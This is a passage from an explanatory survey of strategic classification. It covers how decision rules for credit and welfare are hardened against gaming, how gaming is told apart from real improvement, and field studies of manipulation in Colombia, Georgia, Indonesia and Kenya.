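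In *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024) judge a rule by its errors rather than by the burden it places on people. They seek the rule that minimizes the error rate of the worst-served group after people respond to it. In the score example, this gives a cutoff of 6.5 and an error rate of 5% in each group. But the errors in group A are loans to people who will default, while those in group B are refusals to people who would repay. The equal error rates don't reflect this difference, and B's burden is still twice A's.

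They prove that their method gets close to the best achievable result if the rule-maker knows each group's costs and has enough records from the smallest group. With separable costs, the method tries every combination of one threshold per group, or about a trillion combinations for 1,000 records and four groups. For other costs, they give a faster method, but it relies on a subroutine that finds the best hardened rule, which they had to approximate in their experiments.

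The researchers compared this approximation with simple hardening, which shifts an ordinary rule by the average distance people are willing to move. When all groups could move equally far, the two performed about the same on three of four datasets. When minority groups could move further than the majority, simple hardening did about 2.17, 1.42 and 1.17 times worse by the worst-group measure on data about heart failure, credit and reoffending, respectively. The approximation also did better when minority groups could move less far, which is the more common concern. As in the earlier experiments, the researchers computed people's responses from assumed costs.

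A fixed cutoff is also unfair because it treats some nearly identical applicants differently. With a cutoff of 7, an applicant at 5.01 raises her score and gets the loan, while one at 4.99 leaves hers unchanged and is rejected. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that this happens with any fixed cutoff that accepts some applicants and rejects others, under mild conditions on the features. They propose drawing the cutoff at random. If the lender draws it uniformly between 6 and 8 and applicants respond to the drawn cutoff, the chance of acceptance rises smoothly from zero at an original score of 4 to 100% at 6, but the lender's average error rises from zero to 5%.

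Zuo and Khalili draw cutoffs at random from the most accurate distribution that is smooth enough. On credit scores, F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975 under their strictest setting. On data about law students, it fell from 0.680 to 0.587 under the loosest setting and 0.545 under the strictest. Random cutoffs alone did not narrow the gap between racial groups on the credit data, where acceptance rates still differed by about 35 percentage points. Adding a further constraint reduced that gap to 5 points but lowered F1 to 0.756.

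Treating similar people alike may also create a new way to game the rule. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) points out that people who expect the same treatment as their neighbors have a reason to copy neighbors who were accepted.

### The cost of leaving the rule alone

An unhardened rule also harms people, because it rewards those who can game it most easily. With the cutoff at 5, the lender accepts 70% of A and 60% of B, although only half of each group is qualified. The social burden is zero because no qualified person has to game the rule to get a loan, but A gets twice as many undeserved loans as B.

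This matters to qualified applicants when loans are scarce. Suppose the two groups are equally large, the lender can lend to only half of all applicants, and it chooses at random among those who pass. If applicants don't foresee the shortage, then at a cutoff of 5 a qualified person in either group has a 77% chance of a loan. At 7, qualified members of A are certain to get one and qualified members of B have an 80% chance. So even B's qualified members have a slightly better chance under the hardened rule, though some of them now have to pay to pass. At 6, the chance is 91% for qualified people in both groups.

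Milli and colleagues similarly argue for a rule that is neither too strict nor too lax when aid organizations decide whom to help after a disaster. People in need may find it very hard to prove their need, so a strict rule is cruel, but a lax one lets others use up scarce aid. Audits might catch some of the people who don't need aid without making it harder for everyone else to qualify. Gaming can also harm the person who does it, since someone who gets a loan that way may default and damage their finances for years.

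The social burden counts every cost of reaching the cutoff as a loss. Milli and colleagues accept that the burden may be worth imposing if the rule also leads unqualified people to become qualified.

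## When is a change gaming, and when is it real improvement?

In the score example, the lender raised its cutoff from 5 to 7 because applicants could add 2 points without becoming more likely to repay. If the added points instead reflect real improvement, a cutoff of 5 produces no errors, and 70% of applicants end up qualified. A cutoff of 7 also produces no errors, but only 50% of applicants end up qualified, because people who start between 3 and 5 can't reach it and so don't try. A lender who mistakes improvement for gaming therefore prevents a fifth of its applicants from becoming good borrowers, and it can't detect this from its error rate.

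### A definition in terms of causes

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use a causal graph to distinguish gaming from improvement. The graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, so changing a feature can affect only the variables reached by following the arrows from it. The change is an improvement if it raises the label, and gaming if it raises only the prediction.

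Their example is a software company that screens applicants partly by their open-source contributions, the code they have written for public projects. The label is engineering skill. Skill may lead to contributions, because good engineers contribute more, or contributions may lead to skill, because people learn by contributing. The company's records could look the same either way. An applicant who contributes more in order to get hired is improving if contributing builds skill, and gaming if it only reflects skill.

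To judge a whole rule *f*, Miller and colleagues take the average change in the label:

*I*(*f*) = average label after people respond to *f* − average label before.

They say a rule encourages improvement if *I*(*f*) is positive and gaming otherwise. Since *I*(*f*) is an average, a rule can encourage improvement even if most people game it, as long as the others improve enough. The comparison is also counterfactual, because it concerns what this applicant's skill would have been if she had contributed more, given everything her features showed beforehand. We can't determine that just from the skill of other people who already contribute a lot.

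Miller and colleagues show that a rule can encourage real improvement even when it uses only a feature that doesn't cause the label, so avoiding such features isn't a reliable guideline. Suppose practice raises skill, skill raises a test score, and the rule uses only the score. Raising the score does nothing for skill, but the rule still encourages improvement if practising makes the score easier to raise. In their example, the cost function has a term for changing both at once, and the average improvement is exactly the negative of that term's coefficient. A rule-maker therefore has to know people's costs as well as the causal graph.

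### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that a procedure for finding rules that encourage improvement could also be used to find out which variables cause which. The procedure would take a company's records and people's costs, then return such a rule or report that none exists.

They start with a graph whose lines have no arrowheads, so it shows which variables are directly linked but not which one causes the other. For a line between A and B, they ask the procedure for a rule that improves B. They let people change A without effort and make everything else too hard to be worth changing. If A causes B, people can raise B by changing A, so a suitable rule exists and the procedure must find it. If B causes A, changing A cannot affect B, so the procedure must report failure. One request per line is therefore enough to find the direction of every line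 in the graph.

The best new value of A may depend on a person's starting value, but the rule uses only their final features. Miller and colleagues therefore add a copy of A that is too hard to change. The copy preserves the starting value, so the rule can accept exactly those people who changed A to the best value given where they started.

The proof assumes that for every arrow, some change in the cause raises the effect on average. This holds in a broad class of models where each variable depends on its causes plus independent noise. It can fail if a cause makes the effect more variable without changing its average.

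Past records alone don't generally show which of two variables causes the other, though an experiment can. No procedure that relies only on past records can therefore always find a rule that encourages improvement. Miller and colleagues say their results are "not hardness results per se", since they add no obstacle beyond the usual ones in causal inference.

They prove a similar result for the kind of cost function that Milli and colleagues assume in their theorem on social burden. Building such a function from data requires the same causal knowledge, because the cost is zero exactly when a change does not improve the outcome.

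### Rewarding study but not copying

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, start with people's actions rather than their features. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities, and each activity raises one or more features at a known rate. The evaluator has chosen which activities to encourage but sees only the features.

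Suppose a teacher grades students on an exam and homework. A unit of study adds 3 exam points and 2 homework points, while a unit of copying adds 4 homework points. If the exam has weight *E* and homework has weight *H*, a unit of study adds 3*E* + 2*H* to the grade and a unit of copying adds 4*H*. Study raises the grade at least as much as copying if *H* is at most 1.5*E*, so homework can count for up to 60% of the grade without favoring copying. At 70%, a unit of study adds 2.3 points and a unit of copying adds 2.8, so students copy.

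Now suppose students can also pay for exam coaching, which adds 5 exam points per unit and no homework points. Study raises the grade at least as much as coaching only if *H* is at least as large as *E*. The teacher must therefore give homework between 50% and 60% of the weight. Within that range students study because only study raises both scores, even though coaching raises the exam score faster and copying raises the homework score faster.

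If coaching added 8 exam points, no weights on the two scores would make studying a student's best choice. She could replace one unit of study with three-eighths of a unit of coaching and half a unit of copying. She would get the same 3 exam points and 2 homework points and have an eighth of a unit left over. Under any formula that rewards higher scores, she is better off swapping.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that an evaluator can induce an activity exactly when no mix of activities produces at least as much of every feature with less effort. The same test works for a set of activities, and if the set passes, the evaluator can induce any division of effort among them.

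Their proof also shows why a weighted sum is enough for the evaluator. If a mix of activities that takes less effort exists, every formula that rewards higher features fails, however elaborate it is. If none exists, a standard result in linear programming guarantees that some set of weights makes the desired activity raise the student's score at least as much per unit of effort as any other activity. If activities have diminishing returns, the amount of effort the student has affects which weights work, but not whether such weights exist.

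Miller and colleagues point out that the teacher in this model already has causal knowledge, because the teacher knows how many points each activity adds. The theorem also covers only formulas that always reward some further increase, so it doesn't apply to a pass mark. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies that case. In its model, people put in enough effort to pass with a reasonably high probability, and they may not fully understand the rule or what causes what.

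### Raising the average quality of a population

Kleinberg and Raghavan's evaluator deals with one known kind of person. In *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*, Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020) consider a population whose members start with different features, and look for the rule that gives the highest average quality after everyone has responded. They call this measure welfare, although it doesn't subtract what people spend on changing.

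Suppose quality is a weighted sum of many features, and the rule-maker sees only some of them. If people receive a score and value every extra point, the best rule keeps the true weights on the visible features, scaled up as much as the rule-maker is allowed. The rule-maker doesn't need to know how people are distributed, because everyone has the same reason to move in the same direction.

When a rule has a cutoff, only people just short of it change, so the rule's effect depends on how people are distributed. In one of Haghtalab and colleagues' examples, quality depends equally on three features, and the rule-maker sees only two. Everyone has the same value on the first visible feature, but values on the second vary widely. A rule that weights the two equally produces more quality per unit of change, but few people are close enough to the cutoff to respond. A rule that uses only the first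 feature can put the cutoff just within everyone's reach, so that everyone improves.

Finding the best cutoff rule is difficult because the rule-maker must balance how many people will move, how far they will go and how much each step helps. Haghtalab and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that achieves at least a quarter of the best possible gain. It requires a smooth distribution and a tool for finding regions where many people are close together.

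### Three goals that can conflict

A decision rule that improves people's outcomes may not be the one that predicts them best. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) separates the goals of improving people's outcomes, predicting those outcomes accurately, and estimating each feature's causal effect on them.

They imagine a car insurer that can see whether customers own their own car, drive a minivan or have a motorcycle license. It can't see how defensively they drive. Only the license and defensive driving actually reduce accidents, but the three visible features serve different goals:

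- Rewarding car ownership gives the best outcomes. People who buy a new car drive more carefully to protect it, although owning a car doesn't itself prevent accidents.
- Rewarding minivans may help prediction, because many minivan drivers are careful parents. A customer who buys a minivan for the discount doesn't become safer.
- Rewarding motorcycle licenses matches the true causal effects, because understanding motorcyclists makes people safer. But learning to ride also makes them more reckless, and the net result is more accidents.

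The conflict arises because the insurer can't see defensive driving. Shavit and colleagues state that if every feature is visible, the true causal weights achieve all three goals at once. Those weights predict accurately, but the paper's formula for the best outcomes generally gives different weights. Suppose two features have equal effects, and a unit of effort moves one of them twice as far as the other. If the overall size of the weights is fixed, giving the easier feature four times the weight produces the best outcomes, because people then put more effort where it does the most good.

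### Learning causes by changing the rule

A rule-maker can also discover what works by trying different rules. Publishing a rule and watching the results is an experiment, and this is how Shavit and colleagues avoid the obstacle that Miller and colleagues describe.

Shavit and colleagues' method for improving outcomes needs one trial for each visible feature, plus one with no incentive. In the insurance example, rewarding car ownership raises average safety by 2 units because new owners drive more defensively. Rewarding minivans changes nothing. Rewarding motorcycle licenses lowers safety by 1 unit because the added recklessness outweighs the benefit of the license. The insurer should therefore reward car ownership and penalize motorcycle licenses half as strongly, which it can work out without knowing that defensive driving matters. However, its prices will be less accurate during the trials,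 and it must wait for the accident figures after each one. The researchers therefore recommend the method where outcomes arrive quickly, as with short-term credit.

Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, show that ordinary retraining can also reveal causes. In their example, school grades and the make of the parents' car both predict success in a college's records. If the two always go together, a rule that uses only cars fits the records as well as one that uses only grades. But if the college rewards expensive cars, families will rent them for the visit day. Renting a car doesn't help their children do better at college, so the link between cars and success weakens, and the next round of training reduces the weight on cars.

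The college learns only about features that people actually change. Suppose one feature is worth 1 per unit and another is worth 2, everyone starts at zero on both, and the initial rule favors the feature worth 1. Everyone changes that feature, so the college correctly learns its value but has no data about the other. A common way of choosing among rules that fit equally well gives the untested feature zero weight. Nobody then has a reason to change it, so the college never discovers that it is the better feature. Bechavod and colleagues solve this by giving large weights to untested features, but applicants then spend effort on features that may be worthless.

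The method also works only if the changes are real. If students forge their grades, success doesn't follow, so grades look useless even if earning better ones would have helped.

Hidden differences between applicants also make it hard to tell which features affect the outcome. Students from wealthier families may have both higher test scores and higher college grades, even if the test score has no effect on the grades. In *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021) use the rule as an instrument, something that changes the features but affects the outcome only through them. The college varies its weights independently of applicants' backgrounds, then compares how much the features and the outcomes change. If a new rule raises average school grades by 0.2 points and average college grades by 0.1, each point of school grades adds half a point to college grades.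 If another rule raises test scores and college grades stay the same, test scores have no effect.

Harris and colleagues tested this on simulated applicants modeled on the records of 1,000 students, with the true effect of SAT scores on college grades set to zero. Ordinary regression wrongly estimated that each 100 SAT points raised grades by about 0.05 grade points, and more data didn't remove this error. With their method, the error shrank steadily as data from 5,000 applicants came in. The simulated applicants knew the rule and responded exactly as the model assumed, and the college saw everyone's later grades, whereas a real college sees them only for students it admits.

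The method fails if the rule also changes something hidden that affects the outcome. In the insurance example, it would estimate that owning a car adds 2 units of safety when the true effect is zero, because the reward also makes people drive more defensively. An insurer who only wants safer drivers could still use that estimate, since it measures the effect of the reward. But it would mislead an insurer who gave cars away and expected the same result.

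### When people can both game and improve

Recent models let the same population both game a rule and improve. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), an early example, divides the variables into causal, non-causal and unobserved ones, and trains a rule that anticipates changes in both features and labels. The rule-maker has to know which category each feature belongs to.

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) instead lets each person choose between gaming, improving and doing nothing. Improving takes more effort but tends to raise the score further. In a simplified version, suppose gaming adds up to 1 point, while improving adds up to 3 and always makes an applicant able to repay. With a cutoff of 5, applicants who start between 4 and 5 game the score and then default, while those between 2 and 4 improve. If the lender raises the cutoff to 6,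 applicants between 5 and 6 game the score, which does no harm because they would have repaid anyway. Those between 3 and 5 are now too far below the cutoff to reach it by gaming, so they improve. The error falls from 10% to zero, and 70% of applicants end up qualified with either cutoff.

In the full model the gains are uncertain, and some people gamble on gaming even when improving would certainly get them accepted, because gaming takes less effort. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that a firm that anticipates these choices sets stricter cutoffs and brings about more improvement, even if it cares only about its own profit. They also find that fairness constraints can weaken a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve if the firm ignores how people will respond. A firm that anticipates the responses can meet the same constraints without weakening that incentive.

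The rule-maker may also be unsure where the line between good and bad borrowers lies. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) studies this problem for people whose changes alter their true labels. In the score example, a cutoff that is slightly too strict does much less damage than one that is slightly too lenient, because people improve enough to meet it. Suppose the lender's records show defaults at scores up to 4.8 and repayment from 5.5, and the true line is 5. If the lender chooses 5.5, everyone who starts above 3.5 reaches it and repays, so the rule makes no errors. If it chooses 4.8, everyone who starts between 2.8 and 4.8 stops at 4.8, still unable to repay. The rule wrongly accepts them and the people already between 4.8 and 5, who together make up about 22% of applicants.

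These examples treat improvement as all or nothing. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, allow partial improvement. In their model, someone who changes their features gets the same chance of repaying as people who had those features originally. A change might raise that chance from 30% to 45%, so the person has improved but will still probably default. For a single score, they prove that the best cutoff is at least as high as the ordinary one and no higher than the one hardened against pure gaming. They also find that if the rule-maker can't calculate the best rule, the hardened rule is a better substitute than the ordinary one.

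This model doesn't require anyone to sort features into causal and non-causal, but it relies on a strong assumption that the link between features and labels stays the same when the features change. Under this assumption, a child whose parents filled an attic with unread books would have the same prospects as a child who grew up among readers. Accuracy is also harder to guarantee when labels change in response to the rule, because the rule-maker has no records of the new labels before deploying it.

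### Coaching that teaches a little

Exam coaching is hard to classify because it often mixes tricks with real teaching. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education scholar Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of high-stakes tests want the first three and nobody defends cheating, but reallocation, alignment and coaching are less clear.

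Suppose, as before, that a unit of study adds 3 exam points and a unit of coaching adds 5. Study also adds 3 points of mastery, while coaching adds 1. If mastery is the label, coaching counts as improvement under Miller and colleagues' definition, because the student knows more than she did before. But if she would otherwise have studied, she gains 2 fewer points of mastery by choosing coaching. The definition compares her mastery with what it was before, not with what it would have been under another rule. A teacher choosing between grading formulas needs the second comparison, which is closer to Haghtalab and colleagues' approach of choosing the rule with the highest average quality.

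If the label is whether the student will pass her first college course, the answer also depends on where she starts. A student who would have narrowly failed may pass with one extra point of mastery, so the coaching is improvement for her. If a student is far below the line, the same coaching raises her score without changing whether she passes, which makes it gaming.

It is more informative to ask how much the label improves when the score does. A college that treats each exam point as a point of mastery will overestimate the coached student's progress by 4 points, but it will be right about the student who studied. Changing the exam's weight and watching the results won't give the college one reliable figure for how much mastery an extra exam point reflects, because that depends on how students respond. Each extra point comes with a full point of mastery if they study, but only a fifth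 of a point if they use coaching. The college could instead give some students a second exam on the same material in an unfamiliar format. Students who studied should keep most of their gains, while coached students should lose most of theirs.

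## How do people respond to rules for benefits and credit?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers computed people's responses from assumed costs. Studies of welfare programs in Colombia, Georgia and Indonesia, and a large experiment in Kenya, recorded what people actually did.

Economists call a cluster like the one at the cutoff in the score example "bunching", and they look for it in real records as a sign of manipulation. Officials choose the cutoff, so families' poverty levels wouldn't naturally cluster there. If far more families score just on the favorable side of the cutoff than just beyond it, someone has probably influenced the scores. Bunching doesn't show who did it, or whether families changed their circumstances, gave false answers or had help from a local official.

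### Colombia: officials who edited the answers

In the early 1990s, Colombia began interviewing households in poorer neighborhoods to decide who should get public help. A formula turned their answers about housing, utilities, education and family members into a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. An urban family that scored 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance, and later for other programs. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied the records of about 18 million urban residents from 1994 to 2003.

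In the early years, the number of families showed no sharp break at 47. Many people believed that having the interview was enough to qualify, and many local politicians held unusually large numbers of interviews around elections. Municipal officials learned the formula sometime after July 1997, and the number of families then began to drop abruptly just above 47.

Much of Camacho and Conover's evidence suggests that officials caused this. They looked for municipalities where a high proportion of families had given almost identical answers in the same month, which is unlikely if each family lies on its own. Of these families, 97% scored below 47, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. Families could also have caused it by deceiving the interviewer, and Camacho and Conover mention stories of people who hid their assets or borrowed children.

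The recorded score usually matched the recorded answers, so whoever cheated had mostly changed the answers and let the government's software calculate the score. A few municipalities were less careful and recorded many scores of zero, which the answers could not have produced.

The break at 47 was also larger where mayoral elections were closer, which gave mayors more to gain from each grateful voter. It was smaller where there were more community organizations and newspaper readers, who might notice cheating. These are correlations between municipalities, which may differ in other ways. A change in the economy is unlikely to explain the break, because it does not appear in separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, where answers had no effect on benefits.

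None of this evidence measures how much households themselves contributed to the bunching. Camacho and Conover cite other research that found individuals manipulating Colombia's second poverty census. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) report in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* that the published version of the Colombian study put the cost of manipulation at 7% of the national health and social security budget.

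A stricter cutoff might not have helped much. It works in the score example because applicants must spend effort or money on each added point. An official who rewrites answers can probably take a family from 60 to 47 almost as easily as from 50 to 47, and could aim for 40 if the government moved the line there. In the standard model, the person being judged also decides whether to respond and supplies the effort or money. In Colombia, much of the response seems to have come from people seeking votes, and the families whose records they changed may not have known.

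### Georgia: households that asked for a second assessment

Georgia pays cash to poor households based on a similar score. The payment falls in steps as the score rises, with by far the largest drop at 65,000. *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) compared each household's first score with its latest one. The first scores were spread smoothly across every step, but the latest ones bunched just below 65,000.

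The records distinguish reassessments requested by households from those started by the agency. A household that thinks its score is wrong can request a new assessment after a year, while the agency starts one when, for example, a child is born or the household buys a car. Below 65,000, about 35% of households had a second assessment, and this share jumped by 20 percentage points exactly at the line. The whole jump came from households' own requests, which rose from about 10% to about 30%. No other step in the payments produced a jump.

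Households that requested a reassessment because of the threshold were more rural and slightly poorer than others near it. They were 24% more likely to own livestock and 59% more likely to own a car or tractor. At the second assessment, the share of these households reporting livestock fell sharply relative to the change among households that the agency had chosen to reassess. Reported ownership of land and buildings, which are harder to move or misreport, did not change.

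When a household applying for benefits no longer reports a cow, it may have hidden the cow with a cousin or sold it. McConnell and Millán-Quijano mention hiding assets in one passage and selling or misreporting them in another. A household that hides the cow has lied. One that sells it and keeps the money has gamed the score, because it is no poorer than before, but one that sells it and spends the money really is poorer. Benefit rules, unlike lending rules, reward people for looking badly off, so a household that gives up a productive animal to qualify may harm itself.

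McConnell and Millán-Quijano treat a request for reassessment as an attempt at manipulation. But some requests were probably honest, because a household whose first score was unfairly high also has the most reason to complain when it has just missed a large payment. With that caveat, they estimate that manipulation added at least 25% to the government's initial spending on this group. They also find that women took on more formal work when their household's attempt failed, but not when it succeeded.

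### Indonesia: televisions that disappeared only from the answers

In the 18th and 19th centuries, England and Scotland taxed houses by their windows, a visible sign of wealth, and many owners boarded them up. This is the classic case of a real response to this kind of rule. Economists worry that modern poverty scores could discourage people from buying useful things such as phones, livestock or better toilets. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) tested this with a nationwide experiment in Indonesia, in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*.

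Every three or four years, the Indonesian government interviews its poorer households about their possessions and uses a secret formula to decide who gets help. The 2015 round covered 25 million households. Banerjee and colleagues arranged for the government to add two questions, which varied at random among the country's 34 provinces. The first was whether the household owned a flat-screen television in half of the provinces, and how many rooms it had in the others. The second, assigned in the same way, was about either active SIM cards or a modern toilet.

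The formula did not use the new answers, but households had no way to know that. They had reason to expect the questions to come back, since the 2015 census repeated 26 of the 29 asset questions from the previous one. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that, for a household that fully understood the system, losing benefits by owning more would act like a tax of about 15% on consumption.

They then looked at television sales data from shops and a separate national survey of over 250,000 households, which has no role in choosing who gets help. In March 2016, more than six months after the census, households in provinces where the census had asked about televisions were 15% less likely to report owning a flat-screen television in the survey, but sales had not fallen. The researchers estimate that at least 96% of the difference in the survey came from what people reported rather than what they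 owned.

So these households kept their televisions but stopped reporting them, a kind of lying that the standard model leaves out. The census mainly makes the survey's statistics less accurate, but a rule-maker who misreads the survey would conclude that the census makes people poorer. The inaccuracy matters because the same survey supplies Indonesia's poverty rates.

By March 2017, the number of televisions reported no longer differed between the two groups of provinces, perhaps because people had forgotten the question. The questions about SIM cards, rooms and toilets had no detectable effect on what people reported in either year. Phone companies' records showed no fall in SIM cards either, though that estimate is less precise.

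The experiment could not measure lying on the census, because the television question was left off the census in half of the provinces. It also tested only the effect of adding one or two questions to a long list, under a formula that nobody outside the government knew. It does not show how people would respond to a published rule that penalized televisions as openly as the window tax penalized windows.

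### Kenya: putting a price on each change

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that score them on how they use their phones. Borrowers have an incentive to work out what raises their score, and some do. Björkegren and colleagues cite a report about a fraudster who spent months using 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

Björkegren and colleagues built an app that imitates these lenders and installed it on the phones of 1,557 people in Nairobi. It recorded calls, texts, battery use, location and more. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to a trait it predicted from their phone use, such as income. A text or call changes the prediction but not the person's income, so changing how much one texts or calls in response to the payments is gaming.

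The researchers first needed to know how hard each behavior is to change. In some weeks they paid participants a flat amount, to observe their normal phone use. In other weeks they paid for one behavior, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. They set the rates at random, and a few were negative, so participants lost money for each call or text.

To turn the responses into costs, they assume, as Brückner and Scheffer did for spam, that the cost of a change grows with its square. If someone normally sends *x*₀ texts a week and now sends *x*, the cost to her is ½*c*(*x* − *x*₀)², where *c* measures how hard texting is to change. If each text earns her *b*, she keeps adding texts until the next one costs as much as it earns. This happens at

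*x* = *x*₀ + *b*/*c*.

The researchers observe *x*₀, *x* and *b*, so they can solve for *c*. In this model, doubling the reward doubles the change. The data fit this fairly well, except that people responded less to penalties than to rewards.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a later version of the paper, estimated *c* at about 0.035 US cents for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. If paid one cent for each extra text or call, a typical person would add about 29 texts or 2 calls a week. People found it harder to change how many calls they received than how many they made, and easier to send more texts than to change how much the number varied from day to day. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found any change twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

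Many of the separate estimates are rough. The direct measurement for texts, for example, was an extra 24.5 per cent of reward, with a margin of error that includes zero. Taken together, though, the responses to the rewards were far too strong to be due to chance.

### Building and testing the hardened rule

Unlike an ordinary linear rule, the hardened rule uses the weights that best predict income from the behavior that those same weights will produce. For a single feature, the researchers look for the *a* and *b* that minimize the average of

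(*y* − *a* − *b*(*x*₀ + *b*/*c*))²,

where *y* is what they would pay if they knew the person's true income. The weight *b* appears twice, because it both scores the texts and determines how many people send.

If *c* were the same for everybody, everyone would add the same number of texts, and the rule could cancel this out by lowering *a*. The harm comes from differences in *c*. A high count may then belong to someone with a high income or to someone who is good at gaming, and the rule can't tell which. The method therefore tends to put less weight on behaviors that are easy to change. This is what happened to the rule for predicting income:

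| Behavior | Difficulty of changing it (*c*) | Ordinary rule, cents each | Hardened rule, cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Text received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Text sent or received, 6 to 10 pm | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Call made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The ordinary rule heavily penalizes texts, which people can easily cut back on. The hardened rule keeps most of the weight on calls and reduces the penalty for texts by almost three-quarters.

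For the test, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that they were, say, high earners. Some participants saw only this offer. Others also saw the formula, along with a calculator that showed how much any pattern of phone use would earn. The researchers then compared what the app paid with what it should have paid given the person's actual trait. Across all the traits they tested, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was:

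| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Hardened rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the formula raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. With the formula shown, the hardened rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's, a difference that chance would rarely produce. It was still 9.3% higher than the ordinary rule's error when the formula was secret. The researchers use that gap to estimate the accuracy lost by disclosing the formula, which the 2020 version of the paper put at about 8%. With the formula hidden, the two rules had errors too close to tell apart.

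When the formula was shown, the hardened rule's error for income alone was 5% lower, but this difference could easily be due to chance, because each of the two error figures is based on fewer than 100 person-weeks of data. The more reliable result is the average over all the traits, and it depends on which traits the researchers chose. In an appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain that they favored traits for which the two rules differed enough, a criterion that was not in their preregistered plan. They acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are sensitive to gaming. The hardened rule's advantage may be smaller on a trait picked at random.

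The model also predicted the hardened rule's error much more accurately than the ordinary rule's. It predicted an error of $4.02 for the hardened rule with the formula shown, and the actual error was $4.13. For the ordinary rule it predicted $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. People gamed the ordinary rule far less than the model predicted. The predictions implied that hardening would cut the error by almost half.

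The experiment differed from real lending in other ways. Phone use predicted people's traits only weakly, explaining less than 3% of the variation in income, and nobody had a loan to repay. The payment also rose smoothly with the prediction, whereas a lender usually has a cutoff. Real borrowers may also have more to gain than a few dollars, and more time to learn.

Few lenders will run months of experiments to estimate costs, so Björkegren and colleagues also surveyed 171 people, including researchers and American online workers, about how they thought Kenyans would respond to such rewards. The guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs, at 0.30. Even so, in simulations of the income rule, hardening based on the guesses achieved about four-fifths of the improvement achieved with the measured costs. The guesses gave no benefit for predicting intelligence. Both results come from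 the model rather than from people's actual behavior, and the model had already overestimated how much people game an ordinary rule.

### People who don't know what to change

Participants in Kenya who hadn't seen the formula still knew which characteristic the app was meant to predict and could have tried to fake it. Yet across all the rules tested, 61% of the estimated changes in their behavior went in the opposite direction from the one the rule rewarded. In the income challenge, for example, people sent more texts and made fewer calls, although that result could be chance. Among participants who saw the formula, 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction, though most were too small or uncertain to be conclusive individually.

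People can misjudge a rule even when they know something about how it works. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2025) extend the theory to people who misperceive how much weight a rule puts on each feature, and their user studies support the idea. Someone who makes this mistake puts too much effort into one feature and too little into another. Suppose a lender counts a point of feature A three times as much as a point of feature B, and both take the same effort to raise. An applicant who thinks the two count equally may split her effort evenly between them. Her score then rises by two-thirds as much as it would have if she had put all her effort into A.

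Such mistakes don't always benefit the rule-maker. If the lender has published a cutoff of 7 to admit everyone who starts at 5 or above, an unqualified applicant who wastes her effort is still turned down, but a qualified applicant who starts at 5.5 and makes the same mistake may be turned down too. Ebrahimi and colleagues likewise find that biased responses can leave a firm better or worse off than perfectly rational ones.

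People often know neither how their credit score is calculated nor what it is. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman ran a field experiment with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers in the United States, some of whom received messages saying that they could look up their score. These borrowers made fewer late payments, and their scores rose. In a follow-up survey, they were also less likely to overestimate their score, so learning it may have corrected some overconfidence.

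Paying on time raises a credit score, but it is also what the score is supposed to predict, so this response looks more like improvement than gaming. But the messages drew attention to the score rather than explaining how to raise it, and the experiment therefore doesn't show what the same borrowers would do if they knew the full formula.

### Who responds, how fast and in what way

The studies differ too much to give a single rate of response, but in each one, some people who could have gained did not respond. In the score example, every applicant within 2 points of the cutoff moves, but in Georgia, about 70% of the households just above the line never asked for a reassessment, even though the largest step in the payments was just below them. In Kenya, the ordinary rule lost much less accuracy than predicted by a model that assumed fully informed, calculating participants. A lender who assumes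 that everyone will game a rule may therefore set its cutoff too high and turn away qualified people who would not have responded.

People who respond to a rule can do so quickly. The Kenyan participants had less than a week between seeing a formula and being scored by it. In Georgia, households had to wait a year before they could ask for a new assessment, so the program's rules limited how soon they could respond. The Indonesian misreporting was visible within a year of the census and gone a year later, so a single check at the wrong time could miss a response like that.

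How people respond seems to depend on how the rule-maker gets its information. In Colombia and Indonesia, where it came from interviews, households or officials mostly responded by falsifying answers. In Georgia, where someone inspected the household, people changed their movable possessions but not their land or buildings. The Kenyan app recorded behavior directly, so participants had to send real texts and make real calls, which is gaming in the strict sense. Improvement shows up clearly only among the student-loan borrowers, whose easiest way to raise their scores was to pay their bills.

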